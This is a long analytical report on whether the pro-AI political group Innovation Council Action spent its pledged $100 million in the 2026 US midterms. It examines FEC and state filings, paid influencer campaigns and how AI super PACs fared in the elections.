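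Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists the committee's fundraising, spending and cash as zero as of 30 April 2026, so the committee registered before FEC rules required it to. Someone may have wanted to reserve the name or have an account ready for donors. Either way, somebody close to the group was probably thinking about election spending in the autumn of 2025.

A super PAC with the group's website already existed when The New York Times reported at the launch that the group was expected to set one up. Gantt filed to close that super PAC a month later, on 30 April. The group could still have started another, since registering a super PAC takes little more than a form, but Hashim did not report one in November.

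### The 11-minute dissolution

The day before he filed to close the PAC, Gantt filed to dissolve the nonprofit itself. He revoked the dissolution 11 minutes later.

This was most likely a clerical mistake, since 11 minutes is very little time for the people behind a $100 million campaign to change their minds. Gantt was about to close one Innovation Council entity and may have started with the wrong one. However, a nonprofit corporation dissolves through a state registry and a PAC closes through the FEC, so he would have had to do more than click on the wrong line of a form. He could also have had instructions to close both, until someone called to stop him.

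If the dissolution was deliberate, the group probably didn't have much money at the time. A nonprofit that closes has to pay its debts and pass on whatever is left, and one with tens of millions of dollars would normally decide where the money was going before it dissolved. If the filing was a mistake, it isn't evidence about the group's finances. The group did not mention the dissolution in the reply that Transformer published.

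### Charles Gantt and MAGA Inc.

In April, Gantt was the PAC's treasurer and an officer and director of the nonprofit. He is also treasurer of MAGA Inc. and signed its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) on 3 December.

The shared treasurer links the two organizations, but the link may be mostly administrative. A treasurer keeps the books, files the reports and can be personally liable for mistakes, so many political committees hire a specialist. MAGA Inc.'s report lists its address as care of Bulldog Compliance, a firm in Beverly, Massachusetts, which suggests that Gantt does this work professionally. Budowich may simply have gone back to someone he knew. A shared treasurer doesn't show that the organizations shared money or that anyone at MAGA Inc. decided what the new group would do.

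### Transformer's search in June

In mid-June, Transformer searched federal and state records for signs of the $100 million. It found no election spending by the group, no donations from it to other federal PACs, and no record of it buying ads on Meta or Google. By then, five other AI super PACs had together spent more than $44 million on the midterms.

The FEC search is the most reliable of these, because federal reports are in one database and a nonprofit has to report most large sums spent on open campaigning within a day or two. State records are much harder to search because each state has its own system, deadlines and definitions. Transformer said only that it had found nothing "as far as we can tell". The Meta and Google searches cover two of the largest sellers of online advertising but not podcasts, streaming services or ads on X.

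The group posted online but apparently didn't pay for ads there. Its X account shared positive news about AI and clips from *All-In*, the podcast that Sacks co-hosts. In late April it released a YouTube video that celebrated American AI companies and included a clip of Trump. The video had 15 views by mid-June. Even a very small ad budget would have bought more views, so the group evidently wasn't paying to promote it.

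The group's spokesperson denied that its plans had ever depended on Innovation Council PAC and called the article a "lame story" that others had failed to sell to better publications. Transformer said it had received no tip and had checked the FEC's site out of curiosity.

The spokesperson had a point, because a group can close an unused committee and still spend $100 million in other ways. But the spokesperson did not dispute that the group had spent nothing on elections so far, and did not cite any ad, gift or contract as a counterexample, though doing so would have been an easy way to embarrass a publication the group clearly disliked.

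Transformer is a project of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism and gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), according to its *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025). It believes that AI could soon transform society and might pose very large-scale risks, which puts it at odds with a group that once called AI safety concerns a "hoax". Transformer says that its funders do not choose or review its stories.

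Its views may explain why it looked into this group and why the tone is a little mocking. Those views matter less for the findings, because anyone can repeat the FEC search, and the group had a reason and a chance to correct the findings.

### The lobbyist and the three directors

By November, Hashim had still found no record of the group giving to other PACs, but he had found that Nicholas Elliott, the group's director of government affairs, registered as a lobbyist in late October.

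Registering a lobbyist days before an election makes sense for a group preparing to lobby Congress afterwards, but it doesn't help candidates in that election. The timing therefore fits the Times's account of the pledge better than Fox's. The registration may also lead to the first official figure for any part of the group's spending, because organizations that employ lobbyists must report their estimated lobbying spending every quarter. The report for October to December is due on 20 January 2027.

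Hashim's more surprising discovery was a recent company filing in Utah that lists the group's three directors:

- Mark Woolway is president of Craft Ventures, the venture capital firm that Sacks founded in 2017.
- Brian Murray is a partner at Craft and its chief operating officer.
- Chris Applegate appears to be the founder of GrigsbyApplegate, a political consulting and fundraising firm. JD Vance listed him as part of his finance team in 2022, and the Times reported in April 2026 that he oversees Vance's relationships with donors.

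Hashim matched Applegate to the consultant by name and was appropriately cautious about it. He was more definite about the two Craft executives.

The group and the White House did not respond to Hashim, but Craft denied being a donor or involved.

The denial is plausible but narrow. Executives at investment firms often sit on nonprofit boards, and they can do so without the firm's involvement. But the denial covers only what Craft Ventures gave, not what its partners, or Sacks, may have given from their own money. It is also unusual for two senior executives of one firm to hold two of a political nonprofit's three board seats, normally enough to outvote the third director. Even if they serve only as private individuals, they bring the views and contacts they have at work.

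The filing does not show when Woolway and Murray joined. Gantt, whom Transformer described as a director in April, is not among the three, so the board may have changed over the summer. The Craft executives had no formal role in the launch or the $100 million pledge if they joined then. But if they had been there from the beginning, they were running a group that raised money from unnamed donors while the founder of their firm was still making AI policy at the White House. Earlier state filings or the group's tax return could show which is true.

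The board also makes the lack of visible spending a little harder to explain, because two venture capital executives and a fundraiser for the vice president should be able to find donors who care about AI policy. Their involvement is some evidence that the group could have raised a lot of money, but not that it did.

### What the post-election reports add

Any gift the group made in the last three weeks of the campaign would not yet have been public when Hashim published his article on 6 November.

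Reports due on 3 December began to fill that gap. The FEC's *Post-General Report notice for PACs and parties (2026)* required every PAC and party committee to file one, covering the period through 23 November. The FEC says gifts made between 24 November and the end of the year will appear in reports due on 31 January 2027.

MAGA Inc. would have been an obvious place for the group to send money, because the two shared a founder and a treasurer. MAGA Inc. reported receiving $9.9 million between 15 October and 23 November, which would be less than a tenth of the pledge even if all of it came from Innovation Council Action. MAGA Inc. had received another $160.4 million earlier in 2026, but the reports listing those donations were already public when Hashim was looking.

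The $100 million pledge looks modest next to the spending of MAGA Inc., which shows that Trump's allies were not short of money for the midterms. MAGA Inc. had $164.3 million left on 14 October and spent more than $170 million in the final weeks, bringing its spending for the year to about $471 million (see also Greenwood, 2026, *How MAGA Inc. Spent Its Money in the Final Weeks*). It had only $3.5 million left on 23 November.

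Very little of that money appears as advertising under MAGA Inc.'s own name. PaidForPolitics' *Who funds MAGA INC.?*, a profile built from FEC data, lists $44.1 million in outside spending on House and Senate races, $30.1 million of it against James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas. Most of the rest must have gone to other uses, possibly including gifts to other committees. Anyone looking for Innovation Council Action's money therefore has to check other committees' donor lists as well as ads, as Transformer did.

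A tax return for 2025 would show how much the group raised late that year, when, according to Macias, its fundraising had already begun. A total in the tens of millions would make the pledge much more believable. The return could not show whether the group kept the pledge, because the period it covers would end three months before the launch. If the group existed as a legal entity in 2025 and uses the calendar year, its return was due in May 2026, or in mid-November with an extension. Neither Transformer article cites one.

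### Where $1 million would leave a trace

If Innovation Council Action spent $1 million on 20 October 2026, two weeks before the election, whether outsiders could find the money would depend almost entirely on what the group bought.

| Use of the $1 million | Where it would appear | When |
|---|---|---|
| Ad urging people to vote for a candidate | FEC report in the group's name | By 21 October |
| Television ad naming a candidate without urging a vote | FEC report in the group's name | By 21 October |
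| Issue ad naming no candidate | Station's public file if on broadcast television; possibly an online ad archive | Usually within days, if at all |
| Gift to a super PAC | The super PAC's FEC report, with the group as donor | 3 December |
| Gift to another nonprofit | The group's tax return, with the recipient's name | As late as 15 November 2027 |
| Payments to influencers for posts about AI policy | Usually nowhere; possibly the tax return, if one agency got a large contract | As late as 15 November 2027 |

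The dates assume that the ads first ran on 20 October and that the group uses the calendar year for tax.

#### The ads

The ad urging a vote would be the easiest to find. Spenders who aren't registered committees report such ads on the FEC's Form 5, according to *Navigating 2026 Compliance*, a guide from the law firm Nossaman. If the group had put the ad on YouTube, Google's archive of political advertising would probably also have a copy. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns for and against midterm candidates. Leading the Future's Democratic arm paid for one of the ads Koltai found in Google's archive, which praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat running for Congress in Utah, for having "fought back against MAGA".

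Even a prompt FEC report may not reveal who was ultimately paid. In May, the Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC about Leading the Future's two party committees, which had each sent more than 90% of their spending to two Delaware corporations. The payments totaled more than $10 million. Both corporations had registered on the same day and gave mail centers as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). The complaint alleges that this improperly hides the companies that made the ads, though the amounts and the committees spending them were public.

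The issue ad would not appear in FEC records, but broadcasters have to keep public files on political ads, including ads about national issues. For example, the Federal Communications Commission's *Political Files* (2022) include two documents and two invoices for the Council for Innovation Promotion, an unrelated group with a similar name. A station uploaded the first document in mid-September and the last invoice on 12 October.

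These files are useful but tedious to search because each station keeps its own. Transformer did not mention checking them in either article. An expensive national campaign would have left records at many stations, so someone would probably have noticed it. A few issue ads in one or two cities could easily have gone unnoticed, and ads on podcasts or streaming services might have left no public record.

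#### The gifts

The super PAC would have to name Innovation Council Action as the source of the $1 million, but not until its post-election report.

A gift to another nonprofit is much harder to trace. The recipient could keep the donor's name private, and outsiders would usually have to wait for the group's tax return. The public knows about Anthropic's gifts to the nonprofit linked to Public First mainly because Anthropic announced them. Innovation Council Action could have made a gift of the same size without announcing it.

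The second nonprofit could then give money to a super PAC. The super PAC's report would name the second nonprofit as the donor, so a search for Innovation Council Action would find nothing. Federal law forbids making a political contribution in someone else's name, so the group could not lawfully use the other nonprofit just to hide its own gift. But the transfers could be legal if the second nonprofit decided for itself how to use a general donation. There is no evidence that Innovation Council Action moved money this way.

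Another option is to fund a project that is not a separate legal entity. *Left-Wing Dark Money Outfit Accused of Trying to Buy Social Media Influencers*, an article in the conservative Daily Signal, reports that the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a liberal nonprofit, began sponsoring an influencer program called Chorus in April 2025. Donors to the fund can support a sponsored project without disclosing which one. The fund's spokesperson called the arrangement "a very common model for nonprofit work", and conservative groups can use it too.

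#### The influencers

A payment for posts about AI policy normally leaves no election record if the posts don't urge a vote. The money may go to a marketing agency first, and the posts look like the influencers' own opinions. A 2025 commentary in Jewish World Review claimed that no rules required political influencers to disclose such payments. It described how a reporter exposed an alleged campaign against restrictions on buying soda after noticing that several prominent accounts had posted nearly identical messages. Researchers can sometimes find a paid campaign this way, but the posts don't show how much anyone paid.

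### How far the missing records count against the pledge

The missing records are strong evidence that the group spent nowhere near $100 million on openly campaigning for or against federal candidates. PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026) ranks groups by their outside spending in general election races called by mid-November. A group that spent $100 million in those races would have ranked seventh, just ahead of Americans for Prosperity Action at $91.4 million. Innovation Council Action is not in the top ten, and the tenth-place group spent $72.5 million.

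The same kind of search works well for other AI groups. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) used FEC records to trace $50.7 million that Leading the Future and Public First spent on primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores. Reporters would have seen it if Budowich's group had openly campaigned at even a small fraction of that level.

Innovation Council Action might have broken the law by not filing, but an unreported campaign worth tens of millions of dollars is very unlikely, even with an FEC that could not punish anyone. Voters, opposing campaigns and journalists would have been able to see the ads in every race they touched. In *CLC Alleges Dark Money Group Failed to Report Political Ad Attacking Markey* (2026), the Campaign Legal Center accused another nonprofit, MA Progress Action, of failing to report an ad attacking Senator Ed Markey, a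 Massachusetts Democrat. The Center could complain about that ad because people had seen it.

Smaller or less direct spending is harder to rule out. Transformer listed federal, state, Meta and Google records together only for its June search. In his follow-up, Hashim mentions the lack of gifts to PACs but does not say whether he repeated the advertising and state searches. The group could have bought online issue ads over the summer, or helped a candidate for state office, without the spending appearing in either article. Its donors could also have given directly to other super PACs after talking to Budowich. He might count that money toward the $100 million, although no filing would connect it to the group.

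The group couldn't easily spend $100 million in most of the ways that leave no early public record. The main exception is a transfer to another nonprofit, which could move the whole amount in one payment. But if the recipient then spent the money on election ads, those ads would still have appeared in public records under another name.

Spending the money in secret would also have defeated much of its purpose, because Budowich's threat to hold policymakers accountable works only if they know who is behind the spending. Donors might have good reasons to stay anonymous, but the group had strong reason to make its spending known. Most of the $100 million was therefore more likely never spent than spent in secret.

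The group could have raised the money and decided to wait, perhaps because AI had become unpopular with voters or because it wanted to influence the next Congress. It could also have announced a target and failed to find donors. The FEC record would be blank in either case. The 2026 tax return should show which happened, because it will list how much the group raised during the year and how much it had left at the end.

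## What traced online posts suggest about the group's activity

Innovation Council Action has left more traces on social media than in election records. Hashim reports that by November the group was regularly posting videos of Sacks and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. Huang is a natural choice because Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on and wants to sell more of them to China. A couple of employees could find and caption a clip like these every day for a tiny fraction of the pledged $100 million.

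Innovation Council Action's own audience was small, at least in June, when Transformer found just 15 views on its April video. Two investigations by the Midas Project, an AI advocacy group, suggest that somebody paid influencers to spread Innovation Council Action's message. Both appeared on the Midas Project's website, Model Republic. According to Hashim, the first compiled evidence that a paid influencer campaign had amplified some of Innovation Council Action's videos. The second, published on 16 November 2026, covers a much larger set of posts.

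### How Model Republic traced the posts

The second investigation, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, is about Urban Legend, a right-wing firm that runs influencer campaigns for many different clients. Its influencers included Donald Trump Jr. and Kash Patel, now the FBI director, until both stopped posting its links in November 2024. The tracing relies on what happens when someone clicks on one of these links:

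1. An influencer posts a shortened bit.ly link to an article.
2. The link sends the reader to an address at mycreator.studio, which contains a code for the influencer and the campaign.
3. That address forwards the reader to the article almost instantly, so most people never notice it.

The code makes it possible to count the clicks, sign-ups or donations that each influencer brings in. Click tracking is common, but normally the site the reader ends up on does it, whereas here a company in the middle did.

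Outsiders can find the posts by searching for shortened links that pass through mycreator.studio. Model Republic did this on X and found more than 8,000 posts, most of them unrelated to AI. It counted each article or page that the links led to as a separate campaign, and at least two dozen campaigns were about AI. More than 80 influencers took part in the AI campaigns over more than a year, and the latest campaign ended on 10 November.

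There is good evidence that mycreator.studio belongs to Urban Legend's system. In 2022, WIRED identified another web address the firm used for its campaigns, and links to that address had been passing through mycreator.studio since 2021. Many of the newer links end in a tag that gives "urban_legend" as the source of the visit. Model Republic found no links that named another source but not Urban Legend.

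It is a little less certain that every influencer earned money. An archived copy of Urban Legend's web app from December 2023 includes terms offering creators fees for "Conversions", such as clicks. One influencer who had shared more than a hundred of the tracked links also posted an invitation to become "a paid influencer" that linked to Urban Legend's site. The terms and the invitation show how the program normally worked, but someone paid by the click might have earned nothing from a post that their followers ignored. They could also have agreed with the article anyway.

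Some of the articles look paid for too. The site Trending Politics had filed four of its five promoted pieces as "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus". Another site, Upward News, sells advertisements written as editorials. It ran an unsigned article praising the sale of Nvidia chips to China, and the first Urban Legend link to the article appeared within two and a half hours. An advance arrangement seems more likely, although a marketing firm could have spotted the article that quickly by itself. Neither site responded to Model Republic.

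The links don't identify the clients. Most of the AI campaigns either attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" and too distant from Trump, or defended his administration's policy on China and chips, but three of the promoted articles took a cautious or pro-safety view of AI. Urban Legend's campaigns sometimes conflict with each other, so one client may not have paid for all two dozen.

### What connects the group to the campaigns

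Model Republic reported that several campaigns were connected to Innovation Council Action, partly because they promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, the group's senior policy adviser. This promotion supports a link, since marketing firms don't usually send paid traffic to an article unless someone wants it read, and Schachtel's employer is an obvious candidate.

Innovation Council Action isn't the only group that could have paid for the posts. A publisher might have paid to bring readers to its own site, or another client might have liked what Schachtel wrote. Nvidia and its investors, for example, would benefit from articles supporting chip sales to China, whoever wrote them. No published invoice, contract, payment record or admission shows that Innovation Council Action hired Urban Legend.

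The overlap in subject matter is weaker evidence. Some campaigns promoted an interview with Huang, and others a letter from Nvidia about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The group posts videos of Huang too, but so do many people who like Nvidia or own its shares. Other operations also worked in Nvidia's favor. In Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*, published six days earlier, Johnston traced the accounts to an Israeli influence operation, not to Innovation Council Action.

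The first investigation may link the group to the activity more directly, since few others have a reason to pay to promote the group's own posts. But if the posts were clips of Sacks or Huang, an admirer of either man could have paid to spread them. Hashim said only that the evidence was suggestive.

Urban Legend declined to comment to Model Republic. Innovation Council Action did not respond to Hashim, but his article was mainly about the group's directors, so we can infer little about influencers from its silence.

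Even if the group paid for all of this, it would explain only a small part of the $100 million. If 80 influencers had each posted once in each of 24 campaigns at $5,000 per post, a rate that marketing agencies have offered for a TikTok video about AI, the total would be $9.6 million. The real figure was probably far lower, because Urban Legend pays for results and it is unlikely that every influencer joined every campaign.

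### How far to trust the Midas Project

The Midas Project wants the public to know when AI companies are paying for political messages. Its position is clearest in Johnston's *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign*, which argues that people have a right to know who is trying to persuade them and that paid posts on social media look exactly like sincere ones. Johnston also finds it "troubling" that an industry would covertly fund campaigns against legislation. The project therefore has a reason to look for AI money behind posts it dislikes. The article doesn't say who funds the Midas Project, so readers can't tell from it whether the donors have an interest in AI policy.

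That article also shows how much weaker this kind of evidence can be. In February 2026, five conservative accounts posted seven attacks within 27 hours on a Florida bill to regulate large data centers. All seven warned of higher costs and told people to stop the bill, which a committee approved anyway by 24 votes to 1. A month earlier, more than a dozen accounts had used nearly identical words to attack the AI OVERWATCH Act, a federal bill that Nvidia opposed, and two of them had made the same typo.

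Johnston suspected a different marketing firm, Influenceable, because four of the Florida accounts had promoted a film that Influenceable was paid to publicize. But political influencers often copy each other, and an account that takes money for one campaign may join another for free. Johnston admitted the evidence was "not a smoking gun", even after the project learned that one participant in the earlier campaign recruited for Influenceable.

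The Urban Legend investigation is more convincing because it relies on where links go instead of how similar the posts sound. Model Republic also published its data, so a skeptic can check the links without trusting the Midas Project's motives. Inferring the likely client from those links depends more on the project's judgment.

### Build American AI's influencers

The evidence about Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, is much better. WIRED reported in the spring that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to spread the nonprofit's message about China. The reporter, Taylor Lorenz, had received an invitation from one of the agencies, SM4, and several other creators confirmed similar offers.

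Most of the details are in The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026). This press release, from a critic of the industry, quotes WIRED at length. An SM4 employee said the client wanted posts to mention "why beating China is so important". Build American AI's sample script included a warning that China could get personal data "from me and my kids" and ended with "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!"

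The campaign began with left-leaning women who post about family and lifestyle. According to a briefing document, it then sought left-leaning political commentators, business and technology figures, and men who post about lifestyle. Urban Legend's influencers mostly addressed the right, so the industry's message about China was reaching both the left and the right, often through people with no obvious connection to AI.

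The Tech Oversight Project calls these posts "undisclosed influencer ads", which is only partly fair. WIRED described two posts by parenting influencers, one of whom had 412,000 Instagram followers. Both women labeled their posts as advertisements but did not say who had paid, so a viewer might guess that the money came from an app company. One post in the Urban Legend campaigns did name Build American AI.

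| Posts | What viewers could see | Evidence about who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Build American AI's parenting influencers | That the post was an ad, but not whose | Agency employee, briefing document, other creators |
| One post in an Urban Legend campaign | That it was an ad, and Build American AI's name | The post itself |
| Urban Legend campaigns connected to Innovation Council Action | Usually no sign of payment | Promoted articles by the group's adviser |

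Supporters of AI regulation have also benefited from paid posts. In the New York Times article *An Army of Paid Creators Is Carpeting the Web With Political Content*, Bensinger and Thompson (2026) identified more than 100 people whom a progressive group had paid up to $30 per post for videos about the cost of living. They reported that a similar campaign had paid ordinary people to call for tighter rules on AI. Hidden sponsorship therefore occurs on both sides, although much more is known about the industry's campaigns.

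### What the rules require

The FTC expects influencers to disclose when a company pays them to praise its product. *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy* (Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley, 2026) explains that this guidance doesn't apply to political partnerships. The FEC requires many political ads to say who paid for them, but that requirement usually doesn't cover influencers' paid political posts either.

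A client that pays for posts urging people to vote for a candidate may still have to report the payment to the FEC, although the posts themselves might not disclose it. Praising chip sales to China doesn't count as urging people to vote for a candidate, so the group probably didn't break any federal disclosure rule even if it paid for every campaign that Model Republic connected to it.

Platforms can be stricter. TikTok bans paid political content, but Linzer and colleagues point out that creators can evade the ban by not disclosing the payment. The ban therefore gives creators a reason to disclose less. The $5,000 offers for TikTok videos about China may have broken the rule, depending on whether TikTok treats a message about AI policy as political.

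State regulators can also investigate, though it may not lead to much. California's campaign finance regulator investigated undisclosed posts by influencers who had taken money from Tom Steyer's campaign for governor, and closed the case without fines. In Alabama, Representative Barry Moore alleged in a complaint to the FEC that somebody was paying at least eight accounts to attack his military record during the Republican primary, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The FEC didn't have enough commissioners to act on such a complaint.

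Many influencers seem willing to hide a payment if the client asks. In October 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, invented a consulting firm and emailed 60 political influencers. It offered them up to $2,000 for a one-minute TikTok video supporting a congressional candidate's positions, provided they didn't tell viewers about the money. Political Wire's *Political Influencers Caught in Sting* (2026) reports that 21 said they were interested and did not object to the condition, while five declined. Some of those interested might have backed out before making a video, but a real client would have had no trouble finding people.

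Lee Fang's *Is Your Favorite Influencer’s Opinion Bought and Sold?* calls on the FEC to require disclosure of paid political posts, and on Congress to extend the law to influencers. Disclosure might make the posts less useful to the people paying for them. In a July survey by the Rainey Center, 48% of respondents said campaigns should not be allowed to pay influencers to promote candidates, even if the payments were disclosed.

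Clearer rules could also help sincere influencers. Linzer and colleagues note that people can be paid for a post and still believe what they say, and that commenters now often accuse unpaid creators of selling their opinions. One creator told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he turned down offers every day from clients he disagreed with, and wanted clearer transparency laws "so that creators like myself aren't confused".

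## What election results and surveys show about AI money

Innovation Council Action has no election record, so the best guide to what its $100 million might have achieved is the record of the AI groups that did spend. AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). That total comes from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the technology writer Molly White. Most of the money came from Leading the Future, a network that wants lighter regulation, and Public First, a network that wants stronger safeguards.

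### Where the two main networks spent their money

Sledge combined FEC records with independent race ratings to see how much of the money went to close races. The two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, mostly competitive ones, including $21.3 million to support or oppose one candidate, Alex Bores of New York. Only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

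The two networks had spent $8.5 million on the general election by late October, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). If the 5% applies to their primary and general election spending combined, about $3 million went to contested general election races. Advertising in all House and Senate races cost more than $4 billion.

These "direct" spending numbers leave out issue ads by nonprofits such as Build American AI, and they stop a few days before the vote. A race that looks safe in September can also be close by November. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general election races by 26 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and Stan puts its final total at about $10 million, mostly in safe seats.

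Observers had expected AI groups to spend much more. In July, when Leading the Future had $31 million, Axios suggested the biggest spending might still be ahead. Jenkins (2026) reported in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* that by mid-August AI groups had raised $107 million and spent $55.5 million of it on federal races. They spent only about $23 million more by the election, although campaigns normally spend most heavily in the autumn. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million at the end.

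Sledge thinks the networks held back because the public had turned against AI and data centers. Campaign finance and industry observers told him the same, but Leading the Future did not answer his questions, so its motive is an inference. He also said that a few allies in Congress can be enough to stop a bill, which would be a simpler reason to choose safe seats. A group that mainly wants to prevent regulation doesn't need to decide who controls the House.

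Rouhandeh (2026) reports in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* that groups that promote AI had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats by the end of October. The White House had complained a year earlier that Leading the Future would help Democrats. It did help them, but Republicans got more than 60% of the pro-AI groups' money.

### The Bores race

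Alex Bores, a state legislator, co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, which regulates AI developers. In June he ran in the Democratic primary for the 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. The two sums total almost $2 million more than Sledge's figure, perhaps because the two counts include different affiliated groups. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

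Leading the Future therefore got the result it wanted while spending little more than half as much as its rival. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the network did not replace a supporter of safeguards with someone who opposed them. It is also unclear whether the ads caused Bores's defeat, because he faced a strong opponent and the two networks' ads may largely have canceled each other out.

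White thought the race mattered mainly as the super PACs' warning to other candidates who might speak up about regulation. She said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law. If the aim was to warn other candidates, it doesn't seem to have worked very well. Sledge noticed general election candidates competing to appear more concerned about AI safety. Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of ...", although he had an obvious reason to look for something positive after losing.

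Innovation Council Action's $100 million pledge was between four and five times what both sides together spent on this race. The group could not have done much here, though, because few Manhattan Democrats would have taken voting advice from Trump's allies, and an attack from them might have helped Bores. The group's natural targets were in Republican primaries.

AI money also went there, usually in much smaller amounts. The Texas Tribune (2026) described an ad for Chris Gober, a congressional candidate in Texas, that called him a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future's Republican arm paid about $372,000 to air it. The ad mentioned his support for investing in technology to "defeat China" but did not explicitly mention AI. Gober won the nomination. A group led by the founder of MAGA Inc. could have made similar ads in many districts.

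### What happened in November

The AI industry spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive general election race. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to help the Republican candidate, Darline Graham, who lost to Democrat Annie Andrews. Andrews had called her "Data Center Darline." Rouhandeh gave a lower total of $4.5 million a few days before the vote, and White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, gave nearly $4.1 million, including money from Graham's primary runoff.

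The table lists the candidates backed by AI money in the competitive races that White counted as decided by the next morning. The South Carolina figure comes from Stan rather than White. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group, and You Can Push Back is a super PAC focused mainly on AI regulation.

| Candidate | Race | AI money in support | Main source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
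| Darline Graham (R) | South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million | Leading the Future | Lost |
| Mike Rogers (R) | Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million | Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
| Rhett Marques (R) | Alabama 2nd District | $960,000, in the primary | Public First | Lost |
| Susan Collins (R) | Maine Senate | $810,000 | Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
| Laurie Buckhout (R) | North Carolina 1st District | $509,000, in the primary | Leading the Future | Lost |
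| Pete Ricketts (R) | Nebraska Senate | $263,000, in the primary | Public First | Won |
| Ashley Hinson (R) | Iowa Senate | $171,000 | Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
| Roger Marshall (R) | Kansas Senate | $81,000 | Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
| Manny Rutinel (D) | Colorado 8th District | $977,000, in the primary | You Can Push Back | Won |

Seven of the eight Republicans lost, and the only Democrat won. Democrats also did well where AI groups attacked their opponents. Public First spent $600,000 against the Republican whom Rutinel beat. The Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against Buckhout, who lost to Don Davis. *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026) reports that a third group, Tomorrow Together, announced $2.5 million in ads against Marshall and Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Both senators lost.

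Republicans did badly overall. *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026) reports that Democrats gained at least seven Senate seats, including Texas and Kansas, and that NBC projected they would hold at least 258 of the 435 House seats. Marques, backed by Public First, and Buckhout, backed by Leading the Future, both lost. The results in the table follow party much more closely than views on AI.

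### How the two sides read the results

The results are weak evidence that voters rejected the AI industry's position, although Public First's description of them, "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", suggests that voters did. The Republican Public First backed in Alabama also lost. The next Congress will certainly be harder for Leading the Future, though, because Democrats will control both chambers and have been less willing to override state laws.

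South Carolina best supports Public First's reading. Andrews made data centers part of her campaign, and Graham lost a state that Republicans usually win. The AI money may even have hurt Graham by making the nickname more believable. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats in key races. But Republicans also lost Kansas, where AI groups had spent almost nothing on their candidate, so Graham might have lost even without the nickname.

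Leading the Future can reasonably argue that its spending worked. Bores lost, Graham and Buckhout won their nominations with its help, and most of its general election money went to candidates who were going to win anyway and may remember who supported them. But White found that the crypto and AI industries described their results much more favorably than the competitive races justified.

In October, before the vote, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, as Stan recounted. His comment is striking because OpenAI's president is one of Leading the Future's largest donors.

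### Why win rates mislead

Suppose a group supports 50 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and 10 who have an even chance. It can expect to win 54 of the 60 races, or 90%, even if its ads don't persuade a single voter.

A spokesman for the crypto network Fairshake claimed 86 wins in 93 races, or about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

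Counting races also leaves out how much was spent on each one. On election night, White's *Election results* listed 88 seats where crypto or AI super PACs had spent money during the primaries. They achieved their goal in 80 of them (91%), but 28% of the money was spent on the losing side. The races that drew the most money were harder to win than the low-spending ones, which were mostly easy.

Low win rates can also mislead. If a candidate who would have lost by six points without a group's ads loses by three, the ads worked unusually well, but the group still records a loss. In a year like 2026, a group that supported only Republicans in close races would have a very poor record whatever it did. Judging the effect of the money requires comparing the results with what would have happened without it, and a count of winners doesn't allow that comparison.

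### Where advertising moves votes most

Political scientists have tried to measure that difference directly. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in which campaigns contacted some randomly chosen voters and not others. Their best estimate of the average effect on whom people voted for in a general election was zero. Contact long before the election sometimes changed minds, but the effect faded before people voted. Persuasion worked better in primaries and ballot measure campaigns.

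The likely reason is the party label. Most voters in a general election already know which party they prefer, which makes them harder to persuade with an ad. In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party, so voters can't choose by party and a few facts about one candidate can matter more.

Most of those experiments tested visits, calls and mail, and few tested television. In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw studied elections from 2000 to 2018. They compared neighboring counties that were in different television markets and so saw different numbers of ads from each side. The ads did move votes, mainly through persuasion rather than higher turnout among supporters. The effects were much larger in races for lower offices than in presidential races, presumably because voters know less about candidates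 for lower offices.

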